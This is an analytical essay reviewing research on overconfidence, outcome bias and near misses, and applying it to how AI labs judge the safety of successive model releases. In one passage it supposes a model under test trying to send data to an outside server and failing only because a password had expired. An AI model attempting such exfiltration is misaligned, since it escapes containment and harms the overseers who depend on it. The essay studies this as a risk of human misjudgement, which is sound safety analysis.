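A lab whose models have behaved better with each release resembles a participant whose wins came late in the experiment, except that the lab may well be right to feel it is learning. Overconfidence could plausibly be attributed to a lab with early successes or to one with recent successes, but a theory that fits both equally well predicts very little. It would therefore be a mistake to pick whichever experiment matches a given lab's history.

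### People with real skill

Games of chance are a limited comparison because AI labs do influence how their models behave. Clark and Wohl note that poker players and stock traders also overestimate their skill, but hesitate to call this an illusion because skill does affect the results of poker and trading.

Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) tested traders at investment banks in the City of London. The traders watched a line rise and fall on a screen like a share index, and tried to push it up by pressing keys. The researchers told them the keys might have some effect, but the line moved at random. Traders who thought they had more influence over the line tended to earn less and to get worse ratings from their managers, including for risk management.

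This suggests that professionals can also have the illusion, and that it may be associated with poor judgement of real risks. However, the study found only a correlation and didn't vary how successful the traders had been. If anything, its results count against the claim that success causes the illusion, because the more successful traders showed less of it.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control participants had over an outcome. Those with little control overestimated it, as Langer's work would suggest, but those with a lot of control underestimated it. Part of the reason is that people can only err upwards when they have no control and downwards when they have complete control. Experiments on lotteries and coin tosses, where participants have no control, therefore could not have found underestimation. A lab with very good safeguards might trust them too little, and we can't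 predict whether a lab will overestimate or underestimate its safeguards without knowing how good they are.

Beginners at a task they can learn give clearer evidence of overconfidence. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) ran four experiments in which people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from only partly reliable symptoms. The participants did not start overconfident, but after just a few cases they had formed theories, many of them wrong, about how to make the diagnosis, and their confidence rose well beyond their accuracy. Further cases exposed some of the errors, and confidence levelled off for a time.

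Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern in two studies of financial literacy. Young adults' ratings of their own knowledge rose quickly with age, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily over the whole of adult life. (Comparing people of different ages is weaker evidence than following the same people as they learn.)

These experiments support the second link better than the coin-toss experiments do, because they compare confidence with accuracy. AI researchers are experts in many ways, but they have seen only a few generations of models. That is closer to the handful of cases that produced the surge in confidence than to the long experience that corrected it. A lab may also have a theory of why its models have behaved well, and a few generations may fit a wrong theory about as well as a right one.

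### How easy tasks mislead people about hard ones

Moore and Healy have an explanation of overestimation that requires no wish to feel in control. As in their quiz example, people finish a task with only a rough impression of how they did, and combine it with what they expected from experience. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × past rate + (1 − w) × new signal

The past rate is how well the person has usually done on similar tasks, the new signal is the rough impression from this one, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past rate.

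Suppose a team is used to succeeding 90 per cent of the time and meets a task on which its true success rate is 50 per cent. Its impression of the new task is imprecise but right on average, so we can take it to be 50 per cent. If the team weights the two equally, it will believe that it succeeds

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose a team estimates its chance of success on a new task as the midpoint between its usual success rate and the true rate for that task. A team used to succeeding 90 per cent of the time that meets a task with a true rate of 50 per cent will estimate 70. It overestimates itself by 20 points, with no motive to deceive itself. The same rule makes a team underestimate itself when a task is easier than expected. A team used to 50 per cent that meets a task with a true rate of 90 per cent will also estimate 70, which is 20 points too low.

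Let V be the variance of the team's success rates across past tasks and N the variance of the error in the new signal. If the success rates and the error are both normally distributed, the most accurate estimate gives the past record a weight of w = N / (N + V). The weights in the example are right if the two variances are equal. If the team's past results varied much less, so that V is only a third of N, then w rises to three-quarters and the team's estimate will be 80 per cent. A consistent record of success therefore leads even people who reason sensibly to make a larger error when the task suddenly becomes harder.

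They are reasoning sensibly, however, only if the new task comes from the same range as the old ones. Some tasks will then turn out harder than expected and others easier, and the errors will cancel in the long run. If tasks keep getting harder, the errors will all be in the same direction. Suppose the true success rate falls from 90 per cent to 80, 70 and then 60 over three generations of models. A team that starts at 90 and averages its last estimate with each new signal will estimate 85, then 77.5, then 68.75. Its estimate falls each time, but the gap between the estimate and the true rate widens, approaching 10 points if the decline continues at the same pace.

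The remedy is to lower the past rate before averaging. If the team in the first example had seen that the new task was harder and expected only 60 per cent, its estimate would have been 55 per cent. So whether the error counts as overconfidence depends on whether the team had reason to expect the change. A lab usually has some reason, since its own capability tests show that the new model can do more. A lab could also give its past record too much weight because it was too sure of what the record meant, which would be overprecision.

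In the model, people rely even more on past expectations when judging rivals, because they know less about how rivals did. If the team that found its task unexpectedly easy believes that it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but gives three-quarters of the weight to the old rate of 50 per cent when judging its rivals, it will estimate their success rate at 60 per cent, even if they did exactly as well. A lab that found weak models easier to manage than it had feared could therefore believe that it was safer than its competitors while still underestimating its own success. In *Overconfidence*, Collins warns against treating these errors as the same. Evidence that drivers think themselves better than average, for instance, does not explain why an executive pursued a disastrous merger.

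### AI labs compared with the participants

Unlike the coin-toss players, who saw every result immediately, a lab sees only the failures that somebody notices, so its evidence is biased as well as noisy. If the team with a past success rate of 90 per cent and a true rate of 50 per cent notices only half of its failures, it will seem to succeed 75 per cent of the time. If it gives equal weight to its past rate and this apparent rate, it will estimate its success rate at 82.5 per cent. More experience, while still missing half of its failures, would lower that estimate only to 75 per cent. In the experiments, by contrast, more experience tended to correct people. The early winners' advantage in confidence disappeared after 24 more tosses, and Sanchez and Dunning's beginners revised their theories as they saw more cases.

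That correction depended on the task staying the same. A lab gets a lot of feedback about everyday problems, such as models making things up or ignoring instructions, so its confidence about those may be fairly well calibrated. It gets almost no feedback about catastrophes, and it is often training the next model by the time it has learned much about the current one. Its staff could remain beginners at judging the largest risks for as long as the models keep changing.

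The experiments also studied individuals who spent minutes or hours on a task and had little money at stake. Lab staff work in groups for months and know that a mistake could be serious. They can consult colleagues who disagree, and they must put their reasons in writing. These conditions might remove much of the overconfidence. But colleagues who have all seen the same run of good releases would share any error that comes from relying on it, and averaging their opinions would not remove that error.

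None of these experiments gave people a run of success on one task and then asked them to judge the risk of a much more dangerous one. The last step in the argument, that labs become worse at judging stronger models, rests only on the arithmetic of Moore and Healy's model and the assumption that lab staff reason in roughly that way. A closer test would ask people to supervise a weak system, randomly vary how well it went, and hide some of the failures. Participants would then read a description of a stronger system and estimate how likely it was to fail. If those with the better record gave lower estimates than the evidence supported, even after reading how the new system differed, that would be much better evidence about labs than the coin-toss experiments provide.

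## Experiments on outcome bias and near misses

A lab that relies on its record assumes that its earlier releases were good decisions. The easiest way to check is to look at how they turned out, but results also depend on luck, so a reckless release can end well and a careful one badly. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

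### The same decision with two endings

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In the first, 20 students read short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

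Each student rated both versions, some way apart in the questionnaire. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, but across seven pairs, decisions that ended well still scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9 per cent.

Baron and Hershey found the same effect with money. Forty people rated the decision of a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, gambling scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Taking the $200 scored about six points lower if the gamble would have paid off than if it would have failed. People can therefore lose credit for caution too, and a lab that held back a model might look foolish if a competitor released a similar one and nothing happened.

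Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had favoured the successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. The hypotheses and analysis plan were preregistered, and each person read only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this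 as the only replication and counts it as a success.

The replication is less clear about what people think they ought to do. Only 44 participants, about 6 per cent, said that the outcome should not count. They showed the bias as well, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others were following a rule they accepted, even if decision analysts reject it. (Aiyer and colleagues made everyone answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have suggested that the answer mattered.)

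Everyone who rated the decision in either version of the bypass experiment knew how it had ended, so we can't tell from the ratings whether success made the decision look better or failure made it look worse. Only the effect of success matters for a lab with a clean record.

### When outcomes are real evidence

An outcome can be evidence of facts we cannot see. If we know only that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision. Similarly, a doctor whose patient died may have overlooked a warning sign that the case description omits. Baron and Hershey accept this, and say that using the outcome is a bias only when it adds no relevant information.

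Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant facts, including the odds. In the gambling cases, a fair roulette wheel settled the result, and the gambler knew nothing the participants didn't. In another experiment, with 29 people, a doctor recommended an operation but did not perform it, could not choose who did, and had no information beyond what was on the page. Participants also predicted how competent the doctor would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Even when the researchers excluded those who thought the outcome was relevant, predictions were 3.4 points higher after a success, a small difference that should have been zero. Some of those who defended using the outcome treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

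The last experiment is the best answer to the objection, because the person with the worse outcome had made the better decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense if the first card was black, because the mystery deck then looked worse than the ordinary one, but not if the first card was red.

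Students said how willing they were to let the classmate choose again, both before and after reading what had happened. Of the 29 who read that both draws had won, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. These changes suggest that success raises trust and that failure alone does not produce the whole effect.

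Baron and Hershey admit that participants may not have fully believed the odds they read. They also point out a second way outcomes can be useful. A red card from the mystery deck is evidence about the next card from it, and a release that goes well is evidence about the next similar release, though often weak evidence. It is not evidence that the lab had good reasons at the time. Suppose staff skipped a test because they were behind schedule, and the model turned out to be harmless. They have learned something about that model, but skipping the test was no more reasonable than if the model had done damage.

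### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. It should worry people more than an ordinary success because it shows how the harm could happen. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. One might have expected the NASA participants to judge the lucky manager more harshly, since NASA had already lost two space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia.

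In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley studied people's choices. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated rover, were paid according to the results, and could look up estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement shows that in one of the experiments, everyone saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

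Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating statistical risk, which one can calculate, from felt risk. Two people may both correctly remember that the chance of damage is 10 per cent, but if one also knows that the rover has come through the same danger before, the figure feels less alarming to that person and driving on seems acceptable. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* applies the same idea to natural disasters, where people with different histories of near misses can react differently to the same stated risk.

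If this explanation is right, the effect would be hard to detect in a lab's documents. The probability in a risk report could stay the same, and even be well calibrated, while its readers became willing to accept more risk. Based on four studies, Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, instead proposes that people neglect the base rate (how often such events generally happen) and give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them. That would be an error in estimating probability, so it would be more likely to show up if staff had to write down their estimates.

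Feeling safer after escaping damage can be reasonable when the risk is uncertain. If the chance of damage is known to be 10 per cent per trip, the risk on the fourth trip is still 10 per cent after three safe ones. But if engineers think the true chance is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero, their expected risk is 5 per cent, and three safe trips should lower it to about 4.2 per cent. The drop is small because three safe trips would happen 73 per cent of the time even if the true chance were 10 per cent.

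A lab can also count the same evidence twice. If a risk report's estimate of 2 per cent already reflects the good behaviour of earlier models, a manager who reads the report and then feels reassured by that behaviour is counting it again.

### "It held" and "it almost happened"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin argue in a 2012 paper that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it (abstract excerpted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

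The researchers, writing on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, call near misses of the first kind "resilient" and those of the second "vulnerable". One of their examples is a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents could conclude that the city is fairly safe from hurricanes or that it was very lucky, and the event alone does not show which conclusion is right.

Risk professionals also seem to become less cautious after near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin studied both risk professionals and members of the public in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). According to a summary on Newswise, people in both groups who had experienced a near miss with a flood or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one.

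Lab staff face a similar choice when they interpret a near miss. If a model under test tries to send data to an outside server and fails because a password has expired, one engineer might report that containment held, and another that only the expired password prevented a leak. The second engineer is right, because nobody planned the obstacle and it may not be there next time. If a filter designed to block such transfers had stopped the model, the first description would be fair, and the incident would be some evidence that the filter works.

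So near misses don't always make people overconfident. To predict their effect on a lab, we would need to know how its staff describe them. Someone writing a safety case has a reason to describe a near miss as "it held", because that can be used as evidence in the argument.

### Learning the odds from experience

A lab may not have had even a near miss with a very rare danger. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people treat rare events when they have to learn the odds themselves. They gave 100 students a series of choices between two options, for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others could sample the results by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked before choosing.

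In one problem, students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36 per cent of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled outcomes. Over six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave the rare event too little weight. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

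Much of it comes from simple arithmetic. Students typically drew only about 15 times in all from the two buttons, and 78 per cent of them met the rare event less often than its true odds would imply. By the formula behind the rule of three, the chance that a 1 per cent event never appears in 50 trials is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605.

About 60 per cent of people who try something 50 times will never see an event that happens once in a hundred tries. Another 31 per cent will see it once, which suggests a rate of 2 per cent, and the remaining 9 per cent will see it more often. The average of all their observed rates is the true 1 per cent, but most of them have never seen the event and could easily conclude that it doesn't happen.

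Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent draws influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, and the first half only 59 per cent. People therefore tend to give rare events too little weight even when they have seen them, since the last one probably happened some time ago.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, object that this result comes mostly from sampling error rather than psychology. When they reanalysed the data using the odds that students had observed, most choices fitted prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice, in which people give rare events too much weight. In their own experiment, 46 students sampled outcomes and then estimated the odds. Their estimates were typically within about six percentage points of what they had seen, so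 they had judged their samples accurately, but the samples were too small. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that sampling error does not explain the whole result.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig), a later review that combined 80 datasets with more than 6,000 participants, largely supports both sides. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when researchers made sure that people saw rare events about as often as their probabilities implied. By the measure closest to the original one, the average gap was only 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly disappeared when both were risky. It is hard to say which case a decision to release a model resembles, because holding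 the model back has a fairly definite cost in lost sales but also carries risks, such as falling behind a less careful competitor.

Lab staff also differ from the students in that they have read about the dangers and know that a catastrophe is possible. This knowledge may not keep them cautious for long. In experiments where people know the odds from the start and repeatedly choose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the certain loss at first. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble.

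Hertwig and colleagues suggest the gap could help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents read that one vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Doctors have the same figure but have rarely seen a case. Lab staff and their outside critics might disagree about AI for the same reason. That would not show who was right, because people who only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight.

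### Reviewing a release that went well

Suppose a lab reviews a release six months later, and nothing has gone wrong. The reviewers have the test results, the risk report and perhaps a record of who disagreed, so they can find out what the decision-makers knew and have little need to infer it from the outcome. The experiments suggest that the outcome would influence them anyway. They might also think better of the people who approved the release, and worse of a colleague who had argued for delay. If the lab then gave the people who approved it more say over the next model, it would be doing what the students did when they trusted the lucky card player.

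Applying Baron and Hershey's findings to how a lab judges its own decisions goes beyond their evidence, because their participants judged other people's decisions. (Baron and Hershey state that they did not test judgments of one's own decisions, although Aiyer and colleagues describe the 1988 paper as covering those too.) They suspected that the bias would extend to one's own decisions and make people "smug in their success". A lab's staff would have more reason than a stranger to judge their decisions favorably, but they also remember the doubts they had at the time.

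Like the coin-toss players, these participants worked alone and had little or nothing at stake, and most read only a few paragraphs that clearly stated the odds. In a group of reviewers, one person who remembers how close a call was may change the others' minds. Experience may help too, as Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among senior people in medicine. But they also cite an experiment in which expert reviewers for academic journals, doing something close to their ordinary work, read manuscripts that were identical except for the results and were more likely to recommend the one with a positive finding.

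The rover and hurricane experiments also involved people facing the same kind of danger again. Even if a lab's staff relaxed no more than those people did, the mistake could be much more serious with a far more capable model. But a large jump in ability might alarm the staff enough to cancel the effect.

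## Field studies of organizations and forecasters after success

Analysts, executives and surgeons make difficult judgements for a living, and records often show how well they performed after a success. Studying them avoids one weakness of the laboratory experiments, in which people did unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. But researchers usually can't control who succeeds in real life, so it is harder to tell what the success caused. The most relevant studies are of forecasters, because a lab that judges the risk of a new model is making a forecast.

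### Analysts after a good run

Stock analysts predict companies' quarterly earnings and soon find out whether they were right. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters. Their next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the other analysts' consensus. Hilary and Menzly think that analysts credit a short run of success to their own ability, become overconfident, and then rely too much on their own information and too little on other people's.

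Hilary and Charles Hsu later found a similar pattern among managers who forecast their own companies' earnings. They examined 5,768 forecasts from 1994 to 2007 and found that managers who had issued a series of accurate forecasts were more likely to do worse the next time (HKUST, 2012). These managers knew their companies from the inside, much as lab staff know their models.

*Are Analysts Still Overconfident?* (2014), a student project at the University of Warwick, repeated the test on analysts with data from 2007 to 2013. The student counted how many of an analyst's last four forecasts had beaten the median, and how long the current streak was. Neither number predicted the size of the next error or its distance from the consensus. But the project covered only 90 analysts and nine companies, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

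### Regression to the mean

An unusually good run normally includes some luck that doesn't last, so results tend to fall afterward even if nobody has become more confident. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 1,600 analysts each have an even chance of beating the median in any quarter. By luck alone, about 100 of them will beat it four times in a row. About 50 of them will beat it again in the fifth quarter, so the group's success rate falls from 100 per cent to 50. Someone who followed only these 100 analysts might conclude that success had made them worse at forecasting.

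If analysts differ in skill, the fall is smaller. Suppose half of them beat the median 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent. Most of those with four wins in a row will be skilled, and the group will beat the median about 57 per cent of the time in the next quarter. Regression to the mean can therefore bring a successful group back towards the average but not below it, so if previously successful analysts do worse than everyone else, we need another explanation.

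This test fails if researchers compare each analyst with that analyst's own average, as the Warwick student did to remove lasting differences in skill. Suppose each analyst makes only two forecasts, each equally likely to be good or bad. An analyst with two good or two bad forecasts always matches his own average. For the other analysts, a good first forecast is always followed by a below-average one, and a bad first forecast by an above-average one. Across all the analysts, success therefore seems to make people worse, even though the results were due to chance. The distortion shrinks as the number of forecasts per analyst grows.

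Hilary and Menzly's finding about the consensus is harder to explain in this way. Bad luck can make a forecast wrong, but an analyst who moves away from the other analysts has made a different kind of forecast. (Even this could be a return to normal, if the analysts had stayed unusually close to the consensus during their good run.)

Similarly, if a lab has more incidents after an unusually quiet year, the increase alone does not show that its staff became careless.

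### Asking forecasters how sure they are

A more direct test compares forecasters' stated confidence with what happens. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance executives in the United States every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one in ten chance of rising above. The range between them should have contained the actual return 80 per cent of the time. It did so in 36.3 per cent of more than 13,300 forecasts, and in only 59 per cent even during the calmest quarters.

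This result is less firm than the number of forecasts makes it look, because the executives were all predicting the same 40 overlapping one-year returns, in a decade that included the 2008 financial crisis. But their ranges were also far narrower than past returns would justify, averaging 14.5 percentage points. A range covering the middle 80 per cent of past one-year returns would be 42.2 points wide, and only 3.4 per cent of the executives gave wider ranges than that. If returns are normally distributed with the historical spread, a well-centred 14.5-point range should contain the return about 34 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed figure.

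Ranges this narrow would be even more misleading about rare events. Suppose an executive underestimates the spread of returns by the same factor and gives a very large loss one chance in a thousand. Under a normal distribution, the true chance would be about one in seven. Nobody has measured whether lab staff make errors of this size, but a small probability in a risk report could be far too low for the same reason.

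Executives who were overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Their companies seemed to invest and borrow more, although Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence was the cause.

The executives may have been overconfident before they succeeded, so these findings don't show that success made them overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. The people at the top would then be overconfident on average even if nobody's confidence had changed. A lab could similarly end up with overconfident leaders by promoting people whose bold decisions happened to turn out well.

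Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder (2010) that followed German market forecasters. In a monthly survey, the forecasters gave ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the DAX share index six months later. They were overconfident from the start, and this overconfidence grew after successful forecasts. Experience also made them more overconfident, according to a passage quoted in *Experience Increases Overconfidence*.

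*Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* compares currency forecasters' ratings of their own performance with their actual performance. They were moderately overconfident on average, though many underrated themselves. Forecasters with recent success were more overconfident, while those with longer working experience were less so. The two studies' findings therefore match on recent success but differ on experience. Both studies measure confidence as well as accuracy, so they support the second link, that confidence rises by more than it should, better than the studies of analysts' errors do.

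In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) used 14,800 of the American forecasts to follow individual finance chiefs over 12 years. The finance chiefs' predictions were right on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. After a return fell outside a finance chief's range, that person's later ranges were considerably wider. The researchers see this as consistent with Bayesian learning, in which people adjust their beliefs as evidence comes in.

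A change in luck alone can't explain the wider ranges, since each executive chooses how wide to make them. Regression to the mean could still contribute, because an executive who happens to give an unusually narrow range is more likely to miss and will probably give a wider one next time anyway.

The executives saw the result of every forecast within a year, so they had many chances to learn from their mistakes. Labs get almost no such feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk.

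### Hubris and takeovers

Researchers who study executives often use the word hubris, meaning exaggerated confidence in one's own judgement. *The Origin of Failure* (2017) lists Enron and WorldCom among the corporate collapses blamed on hubris, but notes that the evidence is anecdotal. Outcome bias can distort these stories, since observers who call a failed executive arrogant might have called the same person visionary if the plan had worked. Studies of takeovers are more useful because they compare many decisions.

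In 1986 the economist Richard Roll proposed that hubris explains why companies pay so much for other companies. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and the stock market prices it correctly. One possible buyer wrongly values it at $80 million and another at $120 million. The first makes no offer, because the owners can get a better price on the market. The second trusts its own valuation over the market's and offers too much. Buyers therefore overpay on average even if their valuations are correct on average, because the ones who guess too low never buy.

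This argument suggests another way overconfidence could affect AI, one that doesn't depend on past success. If several labs have similar models, and each releases its model once it judges the risk acceptable, the first to release will often be the one that most underestimates the risk.

Hayward and Hambrick (1997) studied the premiums, or amounts above the market price, that buyers paid in 106 large acquisitions. Premiums were higher when the buyer had recently performed well, when the press had praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive scored high on a measure of self-importance. They measured praise by counting favourable articles in the business press (*Toads and acquisitions*, 2008). The link between these factors and premiums was stronger when the board was less independent, either because it had many company insiders or because the chief executive chaired it. The buyers'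 shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when these signs of hubris were stronger.

Hayward and Hambrick inferred hubris from success and praise rather than measuring confidence directly. A successful company may also pay more for an acquisition because it has more cash, or because its own highly valued shares make the other company look cheap. *The dark and bright sides of hubris*, a critical review, points to a need to clarify the term "hubris", which researchers have defined and measured in several ways.

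Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) proposed that narcissistic chief executives respond less than others to objective measures of their performance and more to public praise. If so, public praise might influence some lab leaders more than their lab's safety record does.

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, asked whether chief executives become overconfident by making deals. They compared how the buyer's share price changed when it announced an executive's first acquisition and when it announced later ones. On average, first deals had no effect on the buyer's value. Later deals reduced it by 1.5 per cent, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. Executives whose earlier deals had done well were more likely to buy again, but earlier success did not prevent the later losses.

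Billett and Qian conclude that executives become overconfident rather than start out that way. An executive who was overconfident from the start would probably have done badly on the first deal too. They also found that executives bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones, which makes it less likely that the executives knew the deals were poor but wanted a larger company anyway. Regression to the mean in the deals' results can't explain these purchases, because the executives made them before anyone knew the results.

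The difference in share prices has other possible explanations. A company may buy the most suitable targets first, leaving worse ones for later. Investors may also expect later deals before they are announced. *Revisiting Acquirer Returns* shows that public information can predict companies' future acquisitions reasonably well up to five years in advance. If investors see an even chance of a deal that would add 2 per cent to a company's value, the share price has already risen by 1 per cent, and the announcement adds only another 1 per cent. This effect would make good deals look less good, but should not make them look like losses on average.

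Success in takeovers may also partly reflect skill, although Billett and Qian suggest that the results of acquisitions are probably due to chance. A company that keeps a chief executive whose last deal succeeded earns about 1 per cent more on its next acquisition, on average, than one that keeps a chief executive whose last deal failed. This difference disappears when the chief executive changes, so some confidence after a good deal is justified.

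In INFORMS's *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008), Billett and Qian advise boards to judge each proposed deal on its own merits, not to accept it because the executive's earlier deals succeeded. For a lab, that would mean asking whether the case for a new model would convince a reader who didn't know how earlier releases had gone. This test is useful but too strict as a rule, because a lab's record with similar models is some evidence about the new one.

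### Airlines and truckers after deregulation

The risk for a lab is greatest when a new model differs from the old ones in an important way. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied what successful organizations do when conditions change. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and its trucking industry in 1980, which suddenly exposed companies in both to new competition. The researchers followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before deregulation and five years after.

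They measured success by profit as a share of sales, compared with the industry median. They measured persistence by how steady seven ratios, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile, stayed at each company after deregulation. Among airlines, an increase of one standard deviation in past success was associated with an increase of 0.83 standard deviations in persistence. Among trucking companies, the figure was 0.24.

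The measure is imperfect because an airline that changed its strategy immediately after deregulation and then kept the new one for five years would look persistent. Still, earlier research on furniture and software companies, hospitals, and radio stations also found that success makes organizations less likely to change.

More persistent companies also saw their profits fall further. The coefficient was −0.82 for airlines but only −0.13 for truckers, and the latter was of borderline statistical significance. Regression to the mean could explain this result, because companies that had done unusually well before deregulation had further to fall and were also more persistent. Audia and colleagues did not adjust for past success in this analysis.

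For the truckers, their published correlations allow a rough check. The later change in performance had a correlation of −0.12 with persistence and −0.44 with past success, and persistence had a correlation of 0.25 with past success. Among truckers with equal past success, the coefficient for persistence would then be

(−0.12 + 0.44 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) ≈ −0.01.

Persistence seems to have done the trucking companies almost no harm beyond the decline we would expect after a good run. The airline result was much stronger, but it came from only 25 companies, all of which had survived all ten years.

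Audia and colleagues then ran an experiment to see why successful people persist. In a computer simulation, 168 business students each ran a mobile phone company for 13 rounds. For the first eight, the best strategy included rapid spending on advertising and sales staff. Then the government opened the market to more competition, growth slowed, and that spending began to lose money. Price cuts and alliances with other companies now worked better. The students received several warnings that deregulation was coming. They could also pay for the opinions of industry executives, and could choose executives who had supported their character's ideas or ones who had questioned them.

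The more successful students kept more closely to the old strategy, and their performance declined as a result. They were more satisfied and more confident that their strategy was correct. They also set higher goals, had more faith in their own ability, and sought less information from the critics.

Because the researchers randomly assigned students to be more or less successful, regression to the mean can't explain why the successful ones persisted. But the researchers produced the success by giving some students more detailed advice about which strategies would work, so those students may have persisted partly because they trusted advice that had proved good. They may also have had more market share to lose.

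Even so, the experiment comes closer than the others to the situation of an AI lab. The students succeeded, conditions changed in a way they had been warned about, and the most successful students adapted least. Outsiders could also look for the result about critics in AI labs. A lab would show a sign of the same problem if it gave outside testers less time or access for its sixth model than for its third, or stopped consulting people who had objected to earlier releases.

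Theorists had expected such a pattern. Sitkin (1992) argued that success encourages an organization to repeat what it did and stop looking for problems, whereas small failures draw attention to problems while they are still easy to fix. He therefore recommended trying things that can fail on a small scale. Levinthal and March (1993) added that practice makes an organization better at its current methods, so new methods look worse by comparison and it searches for them less. An organization that is good at its work also has few failures to learn from.

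A lab that has become good at monitoring its current models might neglect methods it will need for stronger ones. But persistence is often sensible. Audia and colleagues stress that when conditions are stable, it improves efficiency and makes cause and effect easier to see. A lab that changed its safety methods with every model would learn less about whether any of them worked.

### What organizations learn from failure and success

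If success makes organizations complacent, we would expect them to learn more from failure than from success. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested this on organizations that launch rockets into orbit. The study found that past failures improved later performance more than past successes did, and that knowledge gained from failure lasted longer.

One likely reason is that people investigate failures more thoroughly than successes. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* describes how a commission sifted through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews after NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Few organizations would examine a successful launch so closely.

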